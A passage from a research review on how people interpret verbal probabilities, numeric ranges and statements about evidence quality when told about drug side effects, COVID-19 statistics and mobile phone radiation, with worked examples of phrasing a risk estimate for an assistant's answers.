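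| Trust | No usable findings | None |

"Strong" here means that credible studies agree, not that the effect is large. Eight of the ten findings on intention favoured the conclusion in the table, so the agreement is not complete. Several of them tested only the European words, so a leaflet or an assistant that uses "unlikely" might get a different result. The empty row for trust is a serious gap because much of the vaccine research was about trust. The newer search by Yang and colleagues led to the same conclusion about perceived chance.

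### Why the words drift

Words such as "rare" are relative to how often people expect an event to happen, which psychologists call its base rate. People expect headaches to be far more frequent than kidney failure, so a "rare" headache can still be more frequent than a "rare" kidney failure. Readers who adjust for base rates will give the same word different figures for different side effects, but the European scale always assigns it the same frequency band.

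In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people gave slightly lower estimates for severe side effects than for mild ones, 10% against 14% for "rare" and 43% against 50% for "common", although a frightening outcome might be expected to raise estimates. Base rates may explain this, since most people know that kidney failure is less frequent than dizziness. The differences are small compared with the error in both sets of estimates.

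Politeness may explain why severity matters more in some conversations than in leaflets. In 2006 Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed that listeners sometimes take a hedge as tact rather than doubt. A patient whose doctor says they will "possibly" go deaf may suspect that the doctor is breaking bad news gently, and raise their estimate of the risk. The suspicion has some basis, since Andreadis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Juanchich and Sirota in which polite speakers generally conveyed lower risks than less polite ones. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, also note that people can use probability words to save face. Readers have more reason to suspect tact when an assistant opens with sympathy and then writes "possibly" than when they read a printed list of side effects, though none of these studies tested an assistant.

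Phrases also differ in which outcome they emphasise. For a chance of 1 in 1,000, a writer could say "there is a small chance of liver injury", which emphasises that the injury could happen, or "liver injury is unlikely", which emphasises that it probably won't. The first leads naturally to "so watch for yellow skin" and the second to "so carry on taking it". The figures people attach to the phrases don't reveal this difference. According to *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (2013), earlier studies put both "possible" and "not certain" at around 40% to 50%, although "possible" emphasises that something may happen and "not certain" that it may not.

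Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. Their experiments were about forecasts in general, not medicines. If the result also applies to side effects, a doctor who switches from "a small chance" to "unlikely" when describing the same risk changes the implied advice, perhaps without noticing.

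Replacing the European words with better ones would not solve the problem. Büchter and colleagues describe a study in general practice where the two terms with the lowest estimates were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%. English may have no everyday phrase that people read as 1 in 1,000, yet the serious harms they ask about are often about that likely or less likely.

### The case for words, and for using both

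People usually base decisions on the gist of a message, meaning what it amounts to for them, and a number alone doesn't provide that. Someone who reads "0.04%" may remember the figure without knowing whether the risk is worth taking. A verbal label supplies that judgement, and Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that labels such as "low" and "moderate" help people tell a 4% chance from a 7% chance. Words may also be easier to take in when there is a lot to compare. In a study that displayed several birth control methods at once, people found verbal labels easier to understand than percentages.

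Little of the research directly tests whether words serve people who struggle with numbers better than numbers do. Most of the studies in the review by Andreadis and colleagues lacked the details needed to compare readers by education, literacy or numeracy. The review cites other research in which people with more education or numeracy preferred numbers more strongly, while less numerate people could be less comfortable with them. But readers who can't convert percentages still form some idea of how likely a "common" side effect is, and nothing in these studies suggests that their idea is more accurate than anyone else's.

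Education doesn't seem to stop these words from misleading people either. Among the pooled trials that asked people to rate a side effect's likelihood on a six-point scale, one found an unusually large gap between responses to words and to numbers. That trial used university students, while the others recruited from the general public.

*Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70 with varying levels of health literacy* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how much information women received about the probabilities involved in breast cancer treatment. Across the whole sample, women who received no probabilities rated the risk of hormone treatment 0.9 points higher than women who saw them in a graphic. Neither the format nor health literacy significantly changed the women's hypothetical decision, though women with low health literacy reported more negative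 feelings than the others. Omitting the probabilities therefore did not make the treatment seem safer on average, but the experiment did not test words such as "rare".

In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. The exceptions were parents asked about the care of newborn babies and the women at the breast cancer check-ups, where slim majorities of 52% or 53% preferred words. When people could choose words, numbers or both, between 18% and 54% chose both.

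Official guidance also combines words with numbers. The European Commission's 2009 guideline puts a frequency beside each word, and the UK medicines regulator recommends the same, for instance "Common (affects less than 1 in 10 people)". Readers who want a figure get one, and the others can skip it. Companies have been slow to adopt this format. Yang and colleagues describe an audit of 100 leaflets in which only 66% of frequently dispensed products used it.

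Combining words with numbers helps when it replaces words alone. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which Berry and Hochhauser asked 96 people to imagine joining a trial of a skin drug. Half read the European words alone, and half read the words with their figures. The researchers' own paper gives the result in its title, *Verbal labels can triple perceived risk in clinical trials*. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people on probabilities outside medicine. Those who saw numbers, with or without words, came closer to the intended meaning than those who saw words alone.

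Adding the word to a number may do some harm compared with giving the number alone. In a trial of 339 people, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2014) found that adding the European word to a figure raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, four of them significantly. Changing "will affect" to "may affect" made little or no difference, so a hedge next to a figure seems to have very little effect. *A systematic review of factors associated with side-effect expectations from medical interventions* covers two studies that compared the combination with numbers alone. One had mixed results and the other found no effect. Ancker and colleagues judge the evidence insufficient.

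*How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?* (Webster et al., 2017) reports a survey of 1,003 adults in England about the combined format of word and figure. Even when shown the figure, 45% thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them, although at most 1 in 10 users get one. For "rare" side effects, 5.8% thought so. The combination may therefore fail most often with the word "common", which appears in leaflets for mild and useful drugs.

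The official format also gives only a band. "Less than 1 in 10" covers both 9% and 1%, and a reader may assume the risk is about 1 in 10. In a trial with 134 participants, Yang and colleagues found that exact frequencies led to better estimates than bands for two of four side effects of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, and for the overall chance of side effects. An assistant that knows a side effect affects 2 in 100 users would do better to give that figure than to copy "common" from a leaflet. If it adds a word, it could use one that explains what the figure means for the user's decision instead of repeating the frequency more vaguely. This last suggestion is a guess from the evidence, since the trials added only the standard labels.

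None of this is possible for the herbal supplement, because there is no figure to put beside the word. Buyers of many real products are in a similar position. *What has been the impact of the Traditional Herbal Registration (THR) scheme* examined 63 herbal products on sale in the UK in 2017. Only 26 came with a leaflet, and only 15 of those leaflets gave any information on how often side effects occur. The accurate European label for the supplement would be "not known". The ten pooled trials tested the five frequency words but not "not known", so they don't show whether people take it to mean a smaller or larger risk than "rare".

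## Numeric ranges around a statistic

The phrase "less than 1 in 10" on a drug leaflet is a fixed band that a regulator assigned to a word. Researchers can instead give a range that shows how far off their own estimate might be, such as 2 in 1,000 with a range from 1 to 4. Scientists, doctors and journalists often leave such ranges out, partly because they fear that admitting doubt will make the figure and its source look unreliable. Researchers at Cambridge tested whether this happens, at first with statistics that had little to do with health.

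### Unemployment, tigers and migration

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group saw the figure and a vague remark that "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or ...".

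Adding the range or the remark made the number seem more uncertain, but the remark had a much larger effect. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the remark. Only the drop after the remark was statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

The second experiment, with 877 people, varied the amount of uncertainty by halving or doubling the range and by changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". None of this significantly changed how uncertain the number seemed. Readers may not have known whether a range of that size was wide, although this can't explain why "a lot higher or lower" had no more effect than "slightly". All three ranges stayed within 10% of the estimate, so the result may not hold for the herbal supplement, where the top of the range was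 3,000 times the bottom. Still, relying on the width of a range to convey to readers how poor the data are would be unwise.

The third experiment, with 1,200 participants, compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty in a news story about unemployment falling by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure did not significantly lower trust in it. Giving the same range without the central figure lowered trust by about a third of a standard deviation, and writing the range as "±99,000" also lowered trust. The word "estimated" did not affect trust or make readers rate the number as more uncertain.

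In the fourth experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people read about migration from the EU. The remark again lowered trust in the number, by 0.42 standard deviations, while the range and the "±" form did not. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number less whatever the wording, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

The last experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a real article saw that unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not change trust in it, in the statisticians or in the journalist. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because the range was narrow and the 1,531 respondents had chosen to click on a survey. About three-quarters of them had degrees, and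 on average they already trusted the statisticians.

### Hospital care and deaths from COVID-19

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested the same wordings on a health hazard. Between March and May 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. A third of them also read "range between 10% and 34%", and another third read the vague remark.

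The table compares this study with the pooled results of the first four experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. Effects are in standard deviations, relative to people who saw the number alone.

| Outcome | Range, UK experiments | Remark, UK experiments | Range, 12 countries | Remark, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
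| Trust in the source | Not significant | −0.21 | Not significant | −0.09 |

A range therefore slightly reduces trust in the number, but researchers need a very large sample or several pooled experiments to detect the loss. Some loss is reasonable, since a reader who learns that 17% could be 34% has reason to rely on it less. South Koreans reacted more strongly to the range than people elsewhere. Kerr and colleagues considered whether South Korea's high rank on an index of national discomfort with uncertainty might explain this, but Japan and France also rank high and showed no such pattern.

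In their second study, 2,309 UK adults read about daily COVID-19 deaths, either in the past week (555, range 439 to 698) or as a forecast for the coming week (591, range 371 to 1,081). The remark lowered trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76, but the range did not. Neither affected trust in the source. People who saw the figure alone or with a range thought the forecast was more uncertain than the count but trusted both about equally. This result is relevant to drug questions, which are usually about what will happen to the person asking.

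Neither team found that expressing uncertainty significantly raised trust. So the argument for giving a range has to rest on accuracy and on the protection a range gave in the vaccine experiments when a figure later changed.

### Why the remark harms the source only sometimes

The vague remark lowered trust in the source in the first UK experiment and in the 12-country study, but not in the next three UK experiments or in the study of COVID-19 deaths. Kerr and colleagues did not determine the cause.

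Much of the inconsistency could be chance. If the true loss is 0.09 standard deviations, as in the 12-country study, a study the size of Kerr and colleagues' second, with 770 people per wording, would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. With 230 people per wording, typical of a single country in their first study, the chance falls to about one in six. A small, consistent effect would therefore produce mixed results like these. But the loss in the first UK experiment was 0.28, about three times as large, so chance may not explain all of the inconsistency.

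The remark "It could be somewhat higher or lower" also leaves readers to guess whether the quantity is hard to measure or was measured carelessly. A range at least shows that someone has worked out the limits. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that this precision makes people less likely to take the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, though they did not test the idea. It is consistent with a study of UK economic growth figures, cited by Kerr and colleagues, in which Galvão and Mitchell gave readers a reason for the uncertainty. They said that an estimate was likely to be revised as updated information became available, and trust in the source did not fall.

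### Readers who take a range badly

An average can stay the same even when people's opinions shift in opposite directions. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, gave people in Eugene, Oregon, invented news stories about cancer risks from a chemical or a radioactive gas. They tentatively concluded that readers take an agency's discussion of uncertainty as a sign of both honesty and incompetence. According to van der Bles and colleagues, some participants in the same researchers' later work took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while others took them as a sign of the reverse. Kerr and colleagues report that a small subset of participants saw the source as less honest.

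Other readers miss the range or see one that isn't there. In Johnson and Slovic's first study, 272 people answered questions with the story still in front of them. Among those who noticed that their story stated a risk, and whose story mentioned no uncertainty, 58.5% said it gave a range. Some early findings that uncertainty has no effect may just reflect readers' inattention.

Other people focus on one end of the range. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), cites work by Johnson and Slovic in which 22% of participants focused on the highest value. In Johnson and Slovic's drinking-water study, about half did, so the size of this group is uncertain. Starting a range at zero also caused a minor problem. People tended to think the zero meant the government could be wrong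 and the risk was really higher, and they worried less when the range started at 1 in 10 million.

Education may affect how people respond to numeric ranges, but there is little evidence. In the best-known example, a small set of breast-screening focus groups run by Schapira and colleagues, less educated women reacted badly to a confidence interval. The larger experiments do little to settle the question, because about 60% of participants in the first three UK experiments had tertiary education, compared with 46% of UK adults, and Kerr and colleagues did not examine individual differences.

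People who struggle with numbers may put more trust in wording that they understand less well. Kerr and colleagues cite a study of medical diagnoses in which less numerate people trusted broad verbal statements more than statements with figures. They also cite a review concluding that such people understand uncertainty better, and make better decisions, when it is expressed in numbers. An assistant that chose the wording these users trusted more might therefore leave them worse informed.

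### Which forms people follow

EFSA studied how to express scientists' confidence that consumers' exposure to a substance was within the safe level. It held focus groups with 39 people in 2016 and ran an online survey in 2017 with more than 1,900 responses in six languages. In the survey, 96% of respondents considered information about uncertainty at least helpful. Among the general public and media, 45% found a numerical probability most helpful and 35% preferred a statement in words.

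Five of the seven people in the public focus group preferred "about an 80% chance", two preferred words, and none chose a range of probabilities. A table that marked each source of uncertainty with plus and minus signs confused the whole group, who thought the signs cancelled out. Members with little experience of research wanted only the conclusion.

These results call for caution because EFSA and national food agencies promoted the survey, and the focus groups were very small. A range such as "66–90% certain" also describes how sure experts are, which is harder to picture than a range for how many people a drug harms. EFSA mostly asked people what they preferred or found helpful, not what a statement meant. The research on ranges as a whole has a similar gap, since Hart and colleagues found only one study that explicitly asked participants what the message said rather than what they made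 of the risk.

*Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats* (McDowell and Kause, 2021) came closer to testing comprehension. McDowell and Kause showed 1,717 American online workers results for two invented allergy drugs. In one version, 50 out of 100 people on a placebo had strong allergic reactions, compared with 40 out of 100 on the drug. Other participants saw "30 to 50" instead of 40. The results appeared in a table, a bar graph or an icon array, which is a grid of 100 symbols with some coloured in.

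The three displays worked equally well on every measure. When asked for their best estimate, about two-thirds of the people who saw a range gave its midpoint, and their answers varied no more than those of people who saw a single figure. They also remembered the figures about as well, even though they had two numbers to remember. But two-thirds of the participants had degrees, and all had passed a comprehension check to take part. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, however, cites a 2012 study by Longman and colleagues in which people understood ranges less well than single figures.

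### Turning 2 in 1,000 into a sentence

Suppose 4,000 people took a drug in trials and 8 of them suffered liver injury. The estimate is 2 in 1,000. With so few cases, luck could easily have made it 5 or 12 instead of 8. For a rare event, we get an approximate 95% confidence interval by dividing and multiplying the estimate by

exp(1.96 / √8) = 2.0

where 8 is the number of injuries. The interval therefore runs from 1 to 4 in 1,000. An assistant could write:

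"In trials, 2 out of every 1,000 people who took this drug suffered liver injury, but there were so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 4 in 1,000."

The statement needs to include the central figure, 2, as well as the range. If readers behaved like McDowell and Kause's participants, most of those who saw only "1 to 4" would guess 2.5, which is a quarter too high. Leaving out the central figure also reduced trust in the unemployment statistic. The range needs both ends because, in research that Hart and colleagues review, people who saw a single limit tended to think of values close to it. "Up to 4 in 1,000" would probably leave many readers with a figure near 4.

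With the words "the true figure could be", readers can see that the range reflects uncertainty. Without them, some readers might think that the drug harms 1 in 1,000 healthy people and 4 in 1,000 frail ones. Savelli and Joslyn saw a similar confusion when they showed people a graphic of forecast temperatures. Participants seemed to read the ends of the range as the day's high and low.

Hart and colleagues also recommend stating how certain it is that the true figure lies in the range, for instance "with 95% certainty". This works for EFSA, whose experts are supposed to weigh as many sources of doubt as they can before giving a percentage. Automatically attaching the phrase to a confidence interval from a trial would be wrong, because the 95% there describes the method. If researchers repeated an unbiased study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure.

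Our interval accounts only for chance in which 4,000 people took part and what happened to them, not for bias. If doctors in the trials had recognised only half of the liver injuries, the estimate should be 4 in 1,000 and the interval 2 to 8. A bigger study would not fix this. With 80 recognised injuries among 40,000 people, the interval would look more precise, at 1.6 to 2.5 in 1,000, but would exclude the correct figure of 4.

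The interval also doesn't show how many of the injuries the drug caused. If 2 in 1,000 users suffer liver injury, but so do 1 in 1,000 similar people who don't take the drug, the drug accounts for only half of the users' cases. The interval doesn't cover harm that appears after the trials end, or users who are older or sicker than the participants. An assistant could add: "This range does not account for injuries that doctors missed or for people in poorer health than those in the trials." The assistant should describe the quality of the trials and its model uncertainty in separate statements.

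### Ranges and the choice of a treatment

Even when people trust and understand a range, it may put them off a treatment. Ambiguity aversion is a reason to expect this. For example, Hart and colleagues write that people tend to prefer a 30% chance of a gain to a chance somewhere between 20% and 40%.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a purer case. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. Red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, so people must be avoiding the lack of knowledge itself.

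For someone who cares only about the chance of being harmed, a range should make little difference to a single decision, because the decision depends on the average of the plausible chances. If values near 2 in 1,000 are the most plausible and the interval from 1 to 4 covers 95% of the possibilities, that average is about 2.1 in 1,000. A patient who rejected this drug for a rival with a firmly established rate of 3 in 1,000 would accept more risk to avoid uncertainty. Some people may still find that worthwhile, particularly if they can wait for better evidence.

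McDowell and Kause found little sign of ambiguity aversion. They asked participants to imagine having the allergy and to rate on an 11-point scale how likely they would be to take the drug. People shown a range scored 0.26 points lower than those shown a single figure, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 0.57 lower to 0.06 higher). Stedtnitz and colleagues also found no drop in willingness to be vaccinated when they added a range to the rate of serious side effects.

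Neither result rules out ambiguity aversion in a real clinic. McDowell and Kause told participants to assume that no other medication was on the market, so there was no better-known option to switch to. Their ranges also described a benefit. Hart and colleagues cite work by Kuhn in which people were more willing to choose vague options in decisions about losses than in decisions about gains. Side effects are losses, so a range around a harm might put people off less than a range around a benefit, but this is a guess based on experiments that were not about drugs.

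One group in McDowell and Kause's trial got no figure for the drug, only a statement that there were too few studies to estimate its effect. They trusted the information less than other participants did, but were about as willing to take the drug as people who saw a single figure. Their median guess was that it would prevent a strong reaction in 19 of every 100 people. They seem to have assumed that a drug under study probably works. The trial doesn't show what people assume when the missing figure is for a harm, as it is for someone asking about the herbal supplement.

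### When the unlikely event happens

Even a correct estimate can look wrong to the person who is harmed. Jenkins and colleagues studied this in three experiments about natural disasters. In the first, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of how far lava would flow. The expert called a distance of 3.5 km "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions, in either order. The lava then flowed further than 3.5 km.

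The expert lost credibility in every group, most after "unlikely" and least after "20% likelihood". The loss was significantly greater when the number followed the word, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", than when the number was given alone. The researchers report no such difference when the number came first. Hart and colleagues also recommend putting the number first, whereas the UK leaflet format puts the word first.

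This is probably because "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. In related experiments, participants saw a chart of past outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never", although an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

The second and third experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used a flood and a forest fire. A range of "10–30% likelihood" and a single figure of "20% likelihood" protected trust in the expert equally well, and narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference. A range did protect trust better in the vaccine experiments, but there the estimate itself changed, whereas the flood and fire estimates were never wrong. The evidence is mixed, though, because an earlier study by Dieckmann and colleagues found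 that terrorism forecasters who had given a range kept more credibility than those who had given a single percentage.

For an assistant with many users, such cases are certain to occur. If a million users take a drug that injures 2 in 1,000 people after reading that injury is "unlikely", about 2,000 of them will be injured and may conclude that the assistant misled them. Jenkins and colleagues' results suggest that "2 in 1,000" would damage its credibility less. However, their participants only imagined the disasters, none of the scenarios was medical, and a 20% chance is 100 times the drug's 0.2%. The wording also had no clear effect on whether people would evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance afterwards.

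## Mobile phone radiation, a possible hazard without a number

The range of 1 to 4 in 1,000 for the liver drug was based on eight injuries that doctors had counted. There is no such count for mobile phones, because researchers have not shown that phones cause any cases of brain cancer. Some phone users get it, but so did people before phones existed. So when a user asks "can my phone give me cancer?", an assistant has no central figure to put a range around.

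Phones send and receive radio waves, which specialists call radiofrequency electromagnetic fields. Unlike X-rays, these waves carry too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms. Strong fields heat the body, but exposure limits are well below that strength, and nobody has established a way for weaker fields to cause cancer.

### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classifies radiofrequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". IARC's classes rate the evidence that something is a hazard, not the size of the risk. According to IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the agency replaced "risks" with "hazards" in the title of its series of reports that year.

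| Group | Label | Evidence that usually leads to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic | Sufficient evidence in humans | Tobacco |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited evidence in humans, with strong support from animals or mechanisms | Red meat |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals, or strong evidence of a mechanism | Radiofrequency fields, aspartame |
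| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything weaker | Coffee |

"Limited" means that some studies point to a link but chance, bias or another cause could explain it. The slides *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs* (Schubauer-Berigan, 2019) show that any one of the three kinds of evidence is enough for Group 2B, so the group covers quite different situations.

*Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) describes the evidence IARC had on phones. Some studies comparing brain cancer patients with healthy people had linked the disease to phone use, and some animal experiments had found more tumours. Many other studies had found little or no increase. In June 2026, IARC put three phthalates, chemicals that make plastic flexible, in the same group as phone radiation. IARC (2026) reports that the evidence of cancer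 in humans was inadequate for all three, so their classification depended on evidence from animals and about mechanisms.

None of this indicates how many people get cancer. Group 2B could include an agent that gives cancer to 1 heavy user in 100, one that gives it to 1 in 10 million, and a harmless one that seemed harmful in a few early studies. Unlike "rare" in a European drug leaflet, "possibly" has no defined frequency range. Readers may assume one anyway, since people in earlier studies took "possible" to mean a chance of around 40% to 50%.

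### The evidence in 2026

In 2019 the WHO commissioned reviews of radiofrequency fields and health, and Elwood and Karipidis summarise the 13 that resulted. The strongest evidence on people is about cancer. The reviewers examined 63 studies and found, with moderate confidence on the GRADE scale, no increase in brain cancer among mobile phone users. Observational studies can't normally score higher, because the researchers don't control who is exposed. For other cancers and many other outcomes, confidence was low or very low.

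Cancer statistics add a rough upper limit. In New Zealand, the rate of glioma, a type of brain cancer, fell slightly between 1995 and 2020 while phone use became almost universal. According to Elwood and Karipidis, this reasonably excludes an increase of 15% across all users. It also excludes a risk 2.5 times as high in the most exposed tenth of the population, because that would raise the average by the same amount:

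0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.15

A smaller increase, or a large one in a very small group, could still be hidden in the figures.

Experts disagree mainly about the evidence from animals. One of the WHO reviews, by Mevissen and colleagues, reported with high certainty that radiofrequency fields increase brain and heart tumours in male rats. According to Microwave News' *2026 Short Takes* (2026), Germany's radiation protection office and a group led by Karipidis published rebuttals, two other scientists defended the review, and Mevissen's team replied to its critics. Elwood and Karipidis both worked on the WHO reviews of cancer in people, and Karipidis belongs to the commission that drafts international exposure limits, so their summary is not a neutral account of this dispute.

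In January 2026, teams in Japan and Korea reported that they had each exposed 70 rats for two years at 50 times the whole-body limit for the public. Neither found a significant increase in tumours. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) treats this as strong evidence against the Mevissen review. ARPANSA is the Australian radiation regulator, where Karipidis works. It nevertheless accepts that 70 animals per group may be too few to detect a rare cancer reliably. If the radiation gave a tumour to 1 rat in 100, the chance of seeing no such tumour among 70 rats would be

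0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

so an experiment of this size would miss it completely about half the time.

Other questions have hardly been studied in animals. The US government's large rat experiment used 2G and 3G signals. NTP's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation* states that the experiment's equipment does not represent 4G or 5G and that the institute plans no further exposure studies.

Sources also disagree about whether children absorb more phone radiation than adults. Elwood and Karipidis write that researchers have now discounted the idea, but EHN's *European Union study finds children absorb more wireless radiation than adults* (2026) describes 550 computer simulations in which child models absorbed more at frequencies below 6 GHz. Higher absorption does not necessarily cause harm, and a 14-country study of 899 young brain cancer patients found no increased risk from phones.

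EMF-Portal reports that an IARC advisory group has recommended a new evaluation of radiofrequency fields as a high priority, for the later part of the 2025–2029 period. The agency's July 2026 newsletter lists two coming meetings, the later one in October 2027, and neither is about these fields. The US health department has asked experts and the public for evidence (HHS, 2026). *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (Pappas) reports that the request includes stories from people who believe their devices harmed them. Such stories, like the three case reports about the herbal supplement, are weak evidence because they include no comparison with people who were not exposed.

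### Three experiments on describing the doubt

Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, tested how people react to uncertainty about electromagnetic fields. They gave German university students short texts adapted from real statements by health and radiation authorities. Each of the three experiments had a 2×2 design, which independently varied whether the text was certain or uncertain and whether it included an explanation that pointed to gaps in knowledge.

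| Question | Certain text | Uncertain text | Significant effects of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? (109 students) | Phone radiation can cause headaches | This is not proven, but likely | Less clear; more doubt about the experts' competence |
| How large is the risk? (113 students) | 2,400 childhood leukaemia cases worldwide from power lines | 100 to 2,400 cases | None |
| Do exposure limits protect people? (122 students) | They protect against proven risks | Nobody can say conclusively whether they also protect against possible long-term harm | More fear |

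In the headache experiment, using "likely" instead of "can cause" lowered average clarity from about 5.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale and raised doubt about the experts' competence from about 4.0 to 4.9. Perceived risk hardly changed, although the researchers had expected "likely" to make the risk seem smaller. Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that laypeople may not distinguish a likely effect from a confirmed one.

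Adding the lower figure of 100 leukaemia cases did not reduce fear or perceived risk either, perhaps because readers focused on the worst case. In the experiment on exposure limits, the uncertain text raised fear by about half a point but had no significant effect on trust in the limits. In two earlier experiments by Wiedemann and other colleagues, doubts about exposure limits also did not change perceived risk.

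Explaining the uncertainty did not help on any measure. Students who read the uncertain text about exposure limits found it less understandable with the explanation (4.8) than without it (6.0). The researchers think their wording may have encouraged students to blame the experts for not knowing enough, and that an explanation based on the complexity of the problem might have worked better.

These null results are weak evidence of no effect. The comparison of uncertain texts with and without an explanation had fewer than 30 students per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. Most effects in the vaccine and statistics experiments were less than half that size. The headache experiment also compared a hedge with an unhedged warning that went beyond the evidence. An assistant is more likely to be choosing between a hedge and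 "phones are safe", and none of the three experiments tested that comparison.

### When people learn that the evidence is weak

An assistant that can't give a figure can still say how good the studies are. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that tested such statements with almost 6,500 UK residents. All participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die, for instance 8 out of 100. Some also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence. Participants then rated how trustworthy the figure was and how far they and the government should base decisions on it.

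The table shows differences, in standard deviations, from people who read nothing about quality. Where two experiments tested a statement, the table gives both results. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Statement about the evidence | Trust in the figure | Use in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, no reason given | −0.31* | −0.28* |
| Uncertain or low quality, lack of data | −0.28*, −0.23 | −0.19*, −0.21 |
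| Uncertain or low quality, experts disagree | −0.24*, −0.23 | −0.20*, −0.16 |
| Quality "could be high or could be low" | −0.36*, −0.22 | −0.33*, −0.29* |
| High quality, no reason given | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| High quality, experts agree | +0.24*, +0.18 | +0.04, +0.03 |

People who read that the evidence was weak relied on the figure less, as they should. More worryingly, people who read nothing about the quality of the evidence were as willing to use the figure as those who read that it was strong. If an assistant repeats a figure from a poor study without saying how poor the study is, users will probably treat it much like a figure from a good one.

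Participants also treated evidence of unknown quality much like evidence of low quality. Giving a reason made no significant difference, which agrees with the experiments on electromagnetic fields, though those had far smaller samples. A reason may still be worth including, because users can learn from it whether waiting for more research could help.

The experiments measured people's intentions, and every participant saw a number. Findings are mixed on whether a statement about the quality of evidence changes people's use of a protective measure. In two earlier studies by the same team, telling people that the evidence was weak made eye protection against COVID-19 seem less effective, but it lowered their intention to wear it in only one.

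### Missing studies, imprecise estimates and experts who disagree

All three problems affect the research on phones. Nobody has repeated the US rat experiment with 5G signals, 70 rats are too few to measure the rate of a rare tumour precisely, and scientists who read the same animal studies reached opposite conclusions. "The evidence is uncertain" could describe any of these problems, and readers may respond to each differently.

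Gretton and Mastroianni conclude that admitting a gap in knowledge usually does little harm to trust. In one study they describe, students who read news articles about cancer research rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy when the scientist pointed out the limits of the work. When the study was repeated with people in shopping centres, only the journalist gained trust. A scientist who called an estimate of long COVID "of limited significance" did lose trust, possibly because the remark sounded like a dismissal of the whole result.

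Numerical imprecision also tends to have neutral or positive effects, but Gretton and Mastroianni mention an exception involving side effects. People found a source less credible when it gave a range instead of a single figure for the risks of an acne drug. A narrow range reduced credibility when it came from a drug company but not when it came from a local doctor.

People find disagreement harder to accept than gaps in knowledge. When readers saw conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer, they trusted scientists less, and trust fell more when researchers or findings disagreed than when one source changed its advice. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found the same pattern, though the effects were small. Expressing gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard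 deviations, while expressing disagreement lowered it by 0.12.

However, the cause of the uncertainty seems to matter much less when people decide what to do. In a University of Amsterdam experiment, *Navigating doubt* (2026), 946 Dutch participants imagined having a severe headache that existing medicines did not relieve. They read either that a new medicine would work or that this was uncertain because evidence was limited, experts disagreed, or the medicine worked only under some conditions. All three uncertain messages made the medicine seem less effective and lowered people's intention to take it, by similar amounts. None made the message less credible, and people's health literacy made no difference.

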